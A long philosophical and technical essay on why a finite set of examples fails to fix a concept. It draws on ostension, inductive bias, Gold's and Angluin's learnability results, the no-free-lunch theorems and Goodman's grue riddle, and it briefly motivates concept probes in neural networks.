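# Why a set of examples does not fix a concept, and what follows for concept probes in neural networks

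## What it means to give a concept by its examples

To give a concept by its examples is to show someone a few things it applies to and leave them to work out the rest. If someone at a zoo points at a male tiger and says "tiger", the hearer may take the word to mean *striped thing*. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Extensions and Intensions*, adds *dangerous animal*, *male tiger* and *yellow thing* as other possible misreadings. All of these meanings fit the animal in the cage and differ only in which other things they apply to.

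| Possible meaning | The male tiger shown | A tigress | A striped shirt | A crocodile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | applies | applies | does not | does not |
| male tiger | applies | does not | does not | does not |
| dangerous animal | applies | applies | does not | applies |
| striped thing | applies | applies | applies | does not |

Researchers who study artificial neural networks also specify concepts by example. To look for *horse* inside a network, they collect pictures of horses and pictures of other things, then train a simple classifier, called a concept probe, to separate the two groups using the network's internal activity. The pictures replace the pointing finger, so the same doubt arises about which concept they pick out.

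### Instances, extension and intension

An *instance* of a concept is a thing to which the concept applies. The concept's *extension* is all its instances, so the extension of *tiger* includes tigers that nobody has ever seen. Hitchcock, in *Definition*, explains a word's extension as the set of things that the word correctly labels. Yudkowsky leaves out "correctly" when he describes the extension of his own tiger concept as everything he calls a tiger. Taken literally, his description would make it impossible for him to misapply the concept, and people do misapply concepts. Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, mentions a person who sees a muddy zebra and thinks "horse". The mistake does not put the zebra into the extension of *horse*.

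The *intension* of a concept is the condition that something must meet to fall under it. This condition settles possible cases as well as actual ones, for instance whether an animal that no one has yet bred would be a tiger. Concepts with the same intension therefore have the same extension, but the reverse does not hold. (Yudkowsky uses "intension" for something psychological, the pattern of neurons that sorts what he sees into tigers and non-tigers. A pattern of neurons can go wrong in bad light, and a condition cannot.)

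An *example set* is the finite collection of instances by which someone specifies a concept. It may also contain non-instances, things that the teacher marks as falling outside. Write P for the instances in the set, N for the non-instances, and E(C) for the extension of a concept C. Then C fits the example set if

P ⊆ E(C) and N ∩ E(C) = ∅,

that is, if C applies to everything in P and to nothing in N. A *rival concept* is one that fits the same example set as the intended concept but differs from it in extension or intension. With one male tiger in P and nothing in N, *male tiger* is a rival of *tiger*. Adding a tigress to P removes that rival and leaves *dangerous animal* standing; adding a crocodile to N removes *dangerous animal* and leaves *striped thing*. How many rivals survive a given example set is a question for arithmetic.

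### Stating a condition, listing, pointing

Pointing is only one way to define a word, and its weaknesses are easier to judge next to the alternatives.

A definition can state a condition. The FBI's handbook for crime statistics, which Hitchcock recommends as a model, defines murder and non-negligent manslaughter as the willful killing of one human being by another. A police officer can apply that condition to a death of a kind the handbook's editors never thought of. To keep some 17,000 agencies consistent, the editors also added ten scenarios that agencies must count, including a man who falls to his death after an opponent knocks him through a second-floor window, and a list of deaths that they must not count, such as suicides and traffic fatalities. Hitchcock suspects that such examples often help more than the condition. He defines "term" both ways in his own book, and thinks his examples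 and non-examples probably conveyed the meaning better.

It is hard even to find the right condition for *tiger*. A natural attempt is "large carnivorous quadrupedal feline", tawny yellow with dark stripes. Devitt explains that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam rejected descriptions like this as the meaning of the word because a tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger, and tigers in a different environment might have had no stripes. Many people use the words "elm" and "beech" perfectly well but could not describe any difference between the two trees. A short description can also fit things outside the concept. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who hears "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" may picture a giant hornet.

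Stated conditions are also limited because they consist of words. Anyone who defines "tiger" by "striped" and "carnivorous" must explain those words too. Devitt concludes that the explanation must at some point link some words directly to the world. Bertrand Russell thought that pointing provides this link, and that every definition in words ultimately depends on terms that people learn by being shown things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) accepts that pointing can bring new vocabulary into a language, but says that nothing in the logic of pointing makes it the foundation for all other vocabulary. Ludwig Wittgenstein also attacked the view that it is the foundation.

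To define a concept by listing is to name every member of its extension. This works for the seven deadly sins. It does not work for *prime minister*, because nobody knows who the future ones will be, and it is hopeless for *tiger*. One usually cannot display a whole extension either, but Yudkowsky did so for the sentences he had published containing the made-up word "huragaloni" as of 4 February 2008. The only one was the sentence that introduced the concept.

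*Ostension* conveys what a word means by pointing at an example. Yudkowsky classes it as "extensional definition", a term others reserve for listing everything the word applies to. Hitchcock treats the two separately, a distinction worth keeping because a list is complete, whereas pointing gives only a sample that the hearer must extend to new cases. Hitchcock describes two ways to help the hearer. The teacher can point to things that differ in everything except the intended property, as picture books do for "yellow", or to things that are alike in everything except one property, such as a row of crayons that differ only in colour. Either method can fail, and children who learn "fish" from samples may call a dolphin a fish.

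### Three gaps between examples and a concept

Examples can fall short of a concept in three places.

Examples show only part of what a concept covers, and they do not determine the rest. A child who hears an adult call one Dalmatian "dog" does not yet know whether the word applies to poodles.

Even a complete list of actual instances (an extension) can fit two different conditions (intensions). For example, *being George Washington* and *being the first President of the United States* pick out the same man, though someone else could have been the first President.

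Any object has many properties and belongs to many kinds, so pointing at it does not show which of them is meant. A wooden chair is as good an example of *wood* as of *chair*.

The Dalmatian example comes from *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007), a psychological study of how people learn words from few examples. It lists many things "dog" might mean to the child, including all Dalmatians, all mammals, all dogs except Labradors, all spotted things, all running things and the front half of a dog. A child who settles on *all dogs except Labradors* has noticed the right sort of property but applied it wrongly to new cases, while one who settles on *spotted things* has attended to the wrong property. Both will misuse the word, so the gaps overlap in their effects. Devitt's horses also show the overlap. The few horses from which people learn "horse" are also mammals,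 vertebrates, pets and investments, and a learner who takes the word to mean *mammal* has mistaken the respect in which the examples are alike, and so will get the word's extension wrong.

The gaps are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. If a teacher points to a cow and says "not a horse", the pupil can rule out *mammal* as the meaning of "horse". But no actual example can separate *George Washington* from *first President*, because both apply to the same person. Separating them takes a merely possible case, which a teacher can describe but not point at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition is adequate to the extension if it has no actual counterexamples, and adequate to the intension if it has no possible ones.

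As for the respect, *On Ostensive Definitions* (1959) gives an exact account of what pointing leaves out. Suppose that a teacher introduces the word N by showing the things A, B and so on as instances, and K, L and so on as non-instances. Spelled out, the definition runs:

for every x, x is N if and only if x is, in respect R and to degree D, such as A, B, … and not such as K, L, …

R and D are blanks because the teacher has not said in which respect, or how closely, other things must resemble the samples. Until someone fills them in, the formula is not a complete sentence, and it is neither true nor false. Someone who teaches by pointing assumes that *some* respect and degree would make it true, and the hearer has to find them. A few extra words can narrow the search. "Smell it" limits the respect to smell. "Touch it" helps less, since a hand can feel temperature, shape, firmness and surface.

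Children manage this search rather well. Xu and Tenenbaum recall an experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett in which an adult directed children to two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out from one or two requests that "chromium" was a colour word for the olive green, and about half still remembered the pairing some five weeks later. The contrast with "blue" had indicated that colour was the relevant respect. Two- and three-year-olds also learn words like "dog" from a handful of instances, often without any non-instances. Since the instances alone fit so many meanings, something else in the child, the situation or the world must be contributing.

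### Two readings of "underdetermined"

Philosophers say that in such cases the examples *underdetermine* the concept. This can mean that the learner cannot tell from the examples which concept the teacher means, or that nothing at all settles which one the teacher means.

In the zoo visit, the adult means *tiger* but the hearer does not know it, and another animal or a question would help. The claim that nothing settles what the adult means is much stronger. It would be true only if the adult's thoughts, past use of the word and surroundings also failed to single out *tiger*, however much anyone knew about them.

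*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, an essay on the American philosopher W. V. Quine, distinguishes two situations in which accounts contradict each other although both are compatible with all the same possible evidence. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and *indeterminate* if there is no such fact. This standard is strict because it concerns all possible evidence, whereas the hearer at the zoo has seen one animal. Quine held that the choice between rival theories in natural science is merely underdetermined, and that the choice between rival accounts of what a language's predicates apply to is indeterminate. According to *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, his claim about the meanings of foreign sentences is that "there isn't anything there to be found", rather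 than that they are hard to discover.

Kripke raised a similar challenge about arithmetic. A person who has always used the plus sign may have meant addition by it, or may have meant some other rule that gives the same answers for every sum worked so far. In a passage quoted in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, Kripke says the challenge "is not really an epistemological one", because even an omniscient God who surveyed the person's whole mental history and behaviour could not establish which rule the person meant.

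A hearer's ignorance of what a speaker means is no evidence that the meaning is indeterminate. After one example, a hearer cannot tell whether the speaker means *tiger* or *striped thing*, but the speaker may still mean one of them in particular. To show that the meaning is indeterminate, one has to go through the other things that might settle it and show that each of them fails.

### Vagueness and ambiguity

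Underdetermination also differs from vagueness and ambiguity. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and ambiguous if it has several settled meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bald" as a word that is vague but not ambiguous, and "bat" (the animal or the club) as one that is ambiguous but not obviously vague.

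A hearer who wonders whether a tigress counts as a "tiger" has not yet learned the word's settled meaning. The tigress is not a borderline case of either candidate concept, since she is clearly a tiger and clearly not a male tiger. Nor is the word ambiguous, because English does not have one word "tiger" for the species and another for its males.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, however, treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because a vague word such as "tall" has many more precise interpretations, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". It acknowledges that these interpretations are close together, whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Whether or not vagueness is a form of ambiguity, a vague word is unclear even to competent speakers, so the unclarity remains after a learner has mastered the word. A learner can face this vagueness in addition to uncertainty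 about which concept is meant. If someone points at a very large man and says "tall", the hearer has to find out whether the word concerns height or weight, and a hearer who correctly settles on height may still not know whether a man of 180 cm is tall.

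## How many concepts fit a finite set of examples

Suppose that a learner describes animals by four yes-or-no attributes: striped, furry, dangerous and male. Each attribute doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are 2^4 = 16 kinds of animal. A concept either includes or excludes each kind, which makes 2^16 = 65,536 concepts. In general, n attributes give 2^n kinds of object and 2^(2^n) concepts. (This is a count of extensions. Two conditions that pick out the same kinds count as one concept, so the number of intensions can only be larger.)

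The male tiger at the zoo belongs to one of the 16 kinds. A teacher who calls it a "tiger" rules out the half of the concepts that exclude that kind, leaving 32,768. Each further kind the teacher labels, as an instance or a non-instance, halves the number again. Once the teacher has labelled six kinds, 1,024 concepts remain, one for each way of labelling the other ten.

Exactly half of those 1,024 concepts include any given unlabelled kind. Each concept can be paired with one that differs from it only on that kind. Both fit the six examples, because the kind is not among them, and only one of the two includes it. With more examples, fewer concepts remain, but they still split evenly on each unlabelled kind. After 15 labels, two concepts are left, and they disagree about the last kind.

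| Attributes | Kinds of object | Concepts | Concepts left after six labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 67 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | about 2.8 × 10^306 |

### Why a learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a machine learning program that treats all the fitting concepts alike can repeat the labels it has seen but has no basis for classifying anything new. For any new example, as many fitting concepts include it as exclude it. The program needs an *inductive bias*, meaning anything that makes it prefer one fitting concept to another. The bias may be a limit on which concepts the program can consider, its *hypothesis class*, or an order of preference among them, such as "simplest first".

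Mitchell's name for the concepts in the hypothesis class that fit the examples is the *version space*. Yudkowsky, in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, adapts an example from Mitchell's textbook in which the concept to learn is *good day for tennis*. Days differ in sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), air (warm or cold), humidity (normal or high) and wind (strong or weak), so there are 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 concepts. The learner sees three days:

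| Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Good for tennis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | warm | high | strong | yes |
| rainy | cold | high | strong | no |
| sunny | warm | high | weak | yes |

With no limit on the hypothesis class, 2^21 concepts, a little over two million, fit the three examples. For each of the 21 unseen days, half of these concepts classify the day as good for tennis and half as bad. A smaller class contains only *conjunctions*, rules that require particular values for some attributes and ignore the rest, such as "warm air and high humidity". There are 108 of these, or 109 with the concept that applies to no day. Only six fit the three examples: sunny; warm; sunny and warm; sunny and high humidity; warm and high humidity; and all three together. All six classify a cloudy, cold day as bad for tennis, although the learner has never seen a cloudy day. They give the same answer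 for seven of the 21 unseen days and conflicting answers for the other 14.

The drawback of this restriction is that the learner cannot consider "sunny or warm", which also fits the data. If that is the real rule, later examples will rule out every conjunction. For instance, no conjunction would accept both a good day that is sunny and cold and a good day that is cloudy and warm while rejecting the rainy, cold day. The version space would then be empty, which would show that the concept lay outside the learner's hypothesis class or that someone had mislabelled a day.

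Yudkowsky calculates that if objects have forty yes-or-no attributes, 64 examples could single out one conjunction, provided that each example rules out half of the remaining conjunctions. Singling out one of all possible concepts would take over a trillion examples, because the learner would have to see every combination of attributes. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", since the bias rules out vastly more concepts than the evidence does.

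### Resemblance does not break the tie

Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that resemblance cannot replace a bias if all properties count equally. A learner going on resemblance would call the next animal a tiger if it were more like the tigers so far than like the non-tigers. If a property is any set of kinds, the four-attribute world has 65,536 properties. Any two different kinds share 2^14 = 16,384 of these, because a property that includes both may include or exclude each of the other 14 kinds. The result is called the *ugly duckling theorem* because a duckling shares exactly as many properties with a swan as two swans that differ in some way share with each other.

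Counting only the basic attributes does not settle which things are alike, because a change of vocabulary can change which attributes look basic. Compare a large striped animal, a small striped one and a small plain one. The small plain animal is the same size as the small striped one, but differs from the large striped one in both size and pattern. Now replace *large* with *matched*, which applies to animals that are both large and striped and to animals that are neither. *Striped* and *matched* together carry the same information as *striped* and *large*. Yet the small plain animal now has something in common with the large striped one, since both are matched, and nothing in common with the small striped one.

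The counting does not show that *matched* is contrived, though it obviously is. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the same freedom when he invented the colour word "grue". Anyone who sorts by resemblance has already decided which respects matter, and so has already filled in R, which pointing leaves blank.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer extended the tie from a single new case to a learner's accuracy over all new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate these results with bowls of oatmeal. The bowls differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two options for each, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to divide them into tasty and not tasty. Someone who has tasted six kinds is left with four possibilities for the last two. Any prediction about those two is entirely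 right in one possibility, half right in two and entirely wrong in one, so the average error is always one half.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent, on average. Cross-validation, for instance, chooses the method that does best on examples held back for testing. Wolpert argued that it is no more justified than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

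The argument's weak point is its average, which gives every possible labelling the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote critics who objected in 1995 that this amounts to assuming a random universe in which nobody can learn anything. In such a universe, however many bowls one has tasted, the next is equally likely to have either label. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows how extreme this assumption is. If the labels of 1,024 objects are written as a string of 1,024 bits, fewer than one in 500,000 such strings can be produced by a computer program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Equal weighting therefore puts almost all the weight on labellings with little or no pattern. The paper argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for simple labellings is enough to learn simple ones.

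Wolpert replied that people who reject equal weights must show that the true weights favour their own algorithm. He also averaged over all possible weightings of the labellings and found that as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he again says that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems, so scientists who trust cross-validation are in effect assuming that some distributions are more likely than others.

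Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the second average only moves the equal weighting up a level, where the same objection applies. Wolpert claims that all algorithms are equivalent, so he has to justify the weights. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole ways the world might be. Their objections seem right, but they don't affect a weaker theorem that needs no weights: for any rule that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. This is enough to show that no method of learning from examples can recover every concept a teacher might have in mind. Each method's bias determines which concepts it will miss.

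### Learning from instances alone

So far the learner has had both instances and non-instances. Young children often learn words from instances alone, and in 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve that way. He treated a language as a set of sentences, but his argument applies to sets of anything, including the extensions of concepts.

In Gold's model, a teacher picks a concept from a known class and lists its instances one at a time, in any order and with repetitions allowed, as long as every instance eventually appears. After each instance, the learner guesses the concept and gets no feedback. The learner *identifies the concept in the limit* if, from some point on, every guess is right. It does not have to detect when it has reached that point.

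Even by this lenient standard, no learner can succeed with a class that contains every finite set and one infinite set. For example, the class might contain all the finite sets of whole numbers and the set of all even numbers. The teacher starts by repeating "2". Repeating it for ever would be a proper listing of {2}, so the learner must eventually guess {2}. The teacher then repeats "4" until the learner guesses {2, 4}, then "6" until it guesses {2, 4, 6}, and so on. If this continues for ever, the teacher lists every even number, but the learner keeps returning to finite sets and never settles on *even number*. If the learner instead settles on *even number* at some stage, the teacher can repeat the current number for ever, and the learner is wrong because the right answer is then a finite set.

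Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, proves a more general version of the theorem, in which the class contains an infinite chain of sets, each larger than the last, and their union. He also corrects several misreadings. The proof covers every function from examples to guesses, so some psychologists were wrong to dismiss the theorem as applying only to learners with no biases. A learner that prefers small sets, for example, will learn some sets in the class and fail on others. The whole class becomes learnable only if some concepts are removed from it.

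The difficulty comes from concepts that lie inside one another, not from the number of concepts. Johnson points out that an infinite class is trivial to learn if no two of its members overlap, because one instance is then enough to identify the concept. When concepts are nested, a learner who takes "tiger" to mean *male tiger* will eventually meet a tigress that the teacher calls a tiger, but one who takes it to mean *dangerous animal* will never meet a tiger that shows the mistake.

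Non-instances remove this obstacle if the teacher eventually labels every object. The learner can go down a numbered list of the concepts and always guess the first one that fits the labels so far. Each wrong concept ahead of the right one mislabels some object, and the learner drops it when that object comes up. With instances alone, this method fails, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, because the learner never drops a concept that comes earlier in the list and contains the right one.

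### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from instances alone. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, state the condition for a class whose members can be numbered L₁, L₂ and so on. Every member L must have a finite subset T, its *tell-tale*, such that

no L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

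This condition means that once the learner has seen everything in T, no smaller concept in the class still fits. If the class contains only *tiger* and *male tiger*, a single tigress is a tell-tale for *tiger*, so the learner can guess *male tiger* until a tigress appears and *tiger* from then on. For larger classes, Angluin's method is to guess the first concept in the list that fits the examples and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. The learner eventually settles on a concept that contains the right one and whose tell-tale lies inside the right one. The right concept then cannot be smaller than the guess, because the condition rules that out, so they are the same.

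Even a simple class can fail this test. Charikar and colleagues consider the set of all integers together with every set that contains all the integers but one. Any finite collection of integers leaves some integer out, so it also fits the set that lacks only that integer. The set of all integers therefore has no tell-tale. Allowing the learner two guesses at a time, one of which has to be right, would help. One guess is always "all the integers", and the other is "all but i", where i is the first integer in some fixed order that has not yet appeared in the examples. If the class also includes the sets that lack two integers, the learner needs three guesses.

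The difficulty Gold found remains even when the examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, rather than chosen by a teacher trying to defeat the learner. Charikar and colleagues report that if a class meets Angluin's condition, a learner's chance of a wrong guess can fall exponentially with the number of examples. If the class fails the condition, then for every learner there is some concept in the class and some distribution for which the chance of error does not go to zero.

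### Producing new instances without identifying the concept

A learner might instead try to produce new instances of the concept. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) keep Gold's hostile teacher but ask the learner for an example the teacher has not yet given, rather than for the concept itself. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its examples are correct. They proved that a learner can do this for every class of infinite sets that can be put in a numbered list, including classes that no learner can identify.

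The integers give an example. Suppose that at each step t the learner names an integer larger than t that has not come up. If the teacher's set lacks the integer i, the learner may name i by mistake, but only while t is less than i. After that every answer is right, though the learner still does not know whether an integer is missing or which one it is.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the general algorithm, which follows the same idea. It keeps a sequence of candidate sets that all fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and takes its answers from the last candidate it has reached in the list. Eventually the right set joins the sequence, and every later candidate is contained in it, so answers from that point on are valid, though they may cover only a small part of the set. The learner in the integer example never names a negative number after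 the first few steps, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a general tension between giving only valid answers and covering the full range of them. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a hierarchy of tasks, since developed, that fall between generation and identification and are graded by how much of the set the learner has to cover.

A pupil who can keep naming tigers forever without a mistake may therefore still not know where the concept *tiger* ends. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) distinguishes generating members of a set, which only requires staying within some infinite safe part of it, from identifying the set, which requires knowing its complete boundary.

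### What a smaller hypothesis class buys

Even with a finite class, which always meets Angluin's condition, a learner may not be able to tell in advance how many instances will be enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a class with two members, all strings of letters and all strings of even length. However many even-length strings the teacher has shown, the next string may have odd length. A learner can do better if it also sees labelled non-instances and is allowed to be wrong about a small share of new cases.

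Suppose a learner receives m correctly labeled objects, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A concept's *error* is the chance that it mislabels another object drawn from the same distribution. The learner will accept an error of up to ε, and a chance of up to δ that the sample leads it to choose a concept with a larger error. Let |H| be the number of concepts in its hypothesis class. The number of examples it needs can then be derived in three steps.

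1. A concept with error above ε labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| such concepts, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm).
3. This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every concept left in the version space has an error of at most ε. The learner can pick any of them.

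Take ten yes-or-no attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A conjunction can require each attribute, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions, and the formula gives 140 examples. That is fewer than one for every seven of the 1,024 kinds of object. For the unrestricted class of 2^1024 concepts it gives 7,128, about seven times as many examples as there are kinds. (The draws can repeat. If all kinds are equally likely, 7,128 draws would miss only about one of them, so the learner would have done little more than memorise the labels.)

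The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, so doubling the class adds only about seven examples here. An eleventh attribute would triple the number of conjunctions and add 11 examples. For the unrestricted class, it would square the number of concepts and so roughly double the number of examples required.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning methods take both data and a chosen hypothesis class as inputs, and that a guarantee for such a method is relative to that class. If the intended concept is not a conjunction, or close to one, then probably no conjunction will fit all 140 examples, and the guarantee will still hold but won't be useful.

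### New cases must come from the same source

The derivation assumes that the examples come from the same distribution used to define the error, so the guarantee covers only new cases drawn from that distribution. Suppose that all the learner's examples come from a zoo where every striped animal is behind bars and every other animal is in an open paddock. *Striped* and *behind bars* are both conjunctions of a single attribute. They give the same label to every animal in this zoo, so if one has no error there, the other has none either, and no number of further examples from the zoo can separate them. They disagree about tigers in a forest, which are striped but not behind bars.

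With ε = 0.1, a concept can also meet the guarantee while mislabeling every member of a kind that makes up 5% of the draws. If that kind is common among the new cases, the concept will often be wrong.

We cannot tell from the examples alone whether new cases come from the same source, because that depends on how someone collected them. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) argues that the expected error can stay large even in a world that favours induction, if the data come from passively observing a complex social system. A researcher who collects pictures of horses from the internet gets the ones that people chose to take and post, and the bound applies to further pictures of that sort.

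## Grue, and what makes some properties better candidates

People who have seen many emeralds, all of them green, expect the next one to be green. In 1955 Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, *grue*, to ask what justifies that expectation. Choose a future time t, say the first moment of 2100. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. A thing does not have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that someone examined in 1990 is grue even if it stays green for ever.

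Goodman's *new riddle of induction* runs as follows.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. Each of those emeralds is also grue, because someone examined it before t and it is green.
3. If all the examined Fs are G, this supports the claim that all Fs are G.
4. So the same emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and support them equally.
5. If nobody examines a certain emerald before t, it is green according to the first claim and blue according to the second.

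Goodman traced the problem to step 3. He concluded that whether examined cases support a generalisation depends on the predicate as well as on the form of the argument. A predicate is *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones, so the riddle is why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not. The counting argument already guarantees that some rival concept gives the opposite answer about any new case. Goodman's example shows that a harmless-looking rule of inference can support the rival too. If the definition of "grue" used "red" or "white" instead of "blue", the rule would also support predicting those colours.

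### The complaint that "grue" mentions a time

Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", to answer the obvious objection that "grue" is suspicious because its definition mentions a time, while "green" simply names a colour. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

| | Someone examines it before t | Nobody examines it before t |
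|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

The table also defines the ordinary colours in terms of grue and bleen. A thing is green if it is examined before t and is grue, or if it is not examined before t and is bleen. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to explain "green", and could therefore object that our word depends on a time, just as we object to "grue".

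Goodman's answer defeats the complaint if we consider only definitions, but people also have to apply these words. We can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we would need the date to tell whether a newly found stone is grue. A native speaker of the other language who could simply see that stones are grue would, after t, have to see a difference between an old green emerald and a newly dug one, even if we could not tell them apart side by side. No known creature sees like that, but this is a fact about eyes and brains that the definitions do not include.

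### Entrenchment

Goodman's solution was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many more predictions. When two generalisations fit the evidence but conflict with each other, we should keep the one with the better entrenched predicate. This rule has the advantages of requiring only a record of past predictions and matching what people do.

The record of past predictions shows which words people have relied on, but it doesn't seem to show that they were right to rely on them. A community that had always predicted with "grue" could cite its own record just as well. Goodman accepted this consequence, holding that a way of sorting things is right because it is entrenched, not the other way round. Entrenchment also gives beginners little help. A two-year-old who learns "dog" from a handful of dogs has hardly any past predictions to consult, and has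 to adopt the community's habits before benefiting from them.

### Would the emerald have been green anyway?

The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that step 3 needs an extra condition rather than a list of approved predicates. The condition is that the examined things would still have had the property without the feature that sets them apart from the rest. Someone who has seen only cooked lobsters has seen only red ones, but should not conclude that all lobsters are red, because those lobsters would not have been red if nobody had cooked them.

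The sampled emeralds differ from the rest in that someone examined them. Jackson simplified the definition accordingly, so that a thing is grue if it is examined and green, or unexamined and blue. If nobody had examined a green emerald, it would still have been green but would not have been grue, because an unexamined thing has to be blue to be grue. So the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" but not "all emeralds are grue".

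This reply treats grue as a case of biased sampling, like the zoo where every striped animal is behind bars. It also handles cases in which the strange prediction is correct. Suppose the lamp that jewellers use to inspect stones turned blue stones green. Every examined stone would be green, but would have been blue if it had stayed in the dark. "Grue" would then pass Jackson's test and "green" would fail it, which is the right result because the stones still in the dark would be blue.

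Goodman also invented the *emerose*, which causes trouble here. An emerose is either an examined emerald or an unexamined rose. Every examined emerose is green, and would have been green unexamined, but that is no reason to think the unexamined ones, which are roses, are green too. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter therefore added the condition that the examined things would still have belonged to the kind if nobody had examined them. An unexamined emerald is not an emerose, so this blocks the inference. Peter Godfrey-Smith then pointed out that the word can be redefined to cover all emeralds plus unexamined roses. The examined emeralds then meet both conditions, so the conditions allow the bad inference again.

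Someone who projects "grue" can also dispute the claims on which Jackson relies. Warren (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Grue*, describes how they can reply that if nobody had examined this emerald, it would still have been grue, and so it would not have been green. We reject that reply because of what we know about stones and light, but we learned those things by projecting predicates like "green". Jackson's condition is useful to people who already agree about which properties stay the same when circumstances change, but it gives a committed user of "grue" no reason to switch.

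### Similarity as an inheritance

W. V. Quine, in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", looked to the learner to explain why some properties are better candidates than others. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will later respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. The reward did not teach it that the ellipse is more like the circle, so it must already have had some standard of similarity. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes Quine as calling such a standard "in some sense innate". In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says that natural selection presumably produced our sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature, since creatures that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones would have left fewer descendants.

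A child can learn "dog" from a few dogs because the child and the adult belong to the same species and start with much the same sense of which things are similar. For the same reason, children learn "green" without having to be told that it does not mean *grue*.

Natural selection does not fully answer Goodman, because it acts only on what has already happened, and up to t a creature that expects grue emeralds makes the same predictions as one that expects green ones. Success so far therefore cannot have favoured green expectations over grue ones. (A brain that keeps track of t might need extra machinery, but then the advantage of expecting green comes from needing less machinery, not from predicting more accurately.) Concluding that standards which have worked will keep working is another induction, so the argument is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman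 Quine* explains that Quine based his confidence in scientific method on science itself and accepted any circularity in doing so.

The circle is a problem for anyone who wants to *justify* projecting "green", but someone who points at an emerald and hopes to be understood needs only that the hearer will in fact think of green. For this purpose, Quine's account seems to me the best available. However, he also says that our standards of similarity change and multiply as we grow up, and that science develops standards remote from the animal ones, so two adults with the same inherited standards may still group things differently.

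### Natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, places the difference between better and worse candidates in the world. He counts every class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, so he faces Watanabe's ugly duckling problem. He answers that a small minority of properties are *natural*. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains that Lewis measured it by the length of a property's shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, which he expected fundamental physics to identify.

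Lewis used naturalness to explain how words and thoughts get their content. What a word refers to depends partly on how people use it and partly on how natural the candidates are. If two candidates fit the use equally well, the word refers to the more natural one, an idea now known as *reference magnetism*. Williams gives the example of Newton's word "mass", which fitted rest mass about as well as it fitted the sum of mass and energy of motion. Physicists now regard rest mass as the more interesting quantity, and we take Newton to have been talking about it all along. People can still refer to grue, as Lewis notes he has just done, but its unnaturalness counts against interpreting a word to mean *grue* rather than an ordinary colour.

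The best argument for this view is that speakers could not fix their meaning by themselves, because whatever they said to fix it would need interpreting too. Lewis reasons that since our words do have fairly definite meanings, something other than our stipulations must help fix them. He makes the same argument about thought. He holds that a correct interpretation will attribute to people the belief that things are green rather than grue, unless something about those people counts against it.

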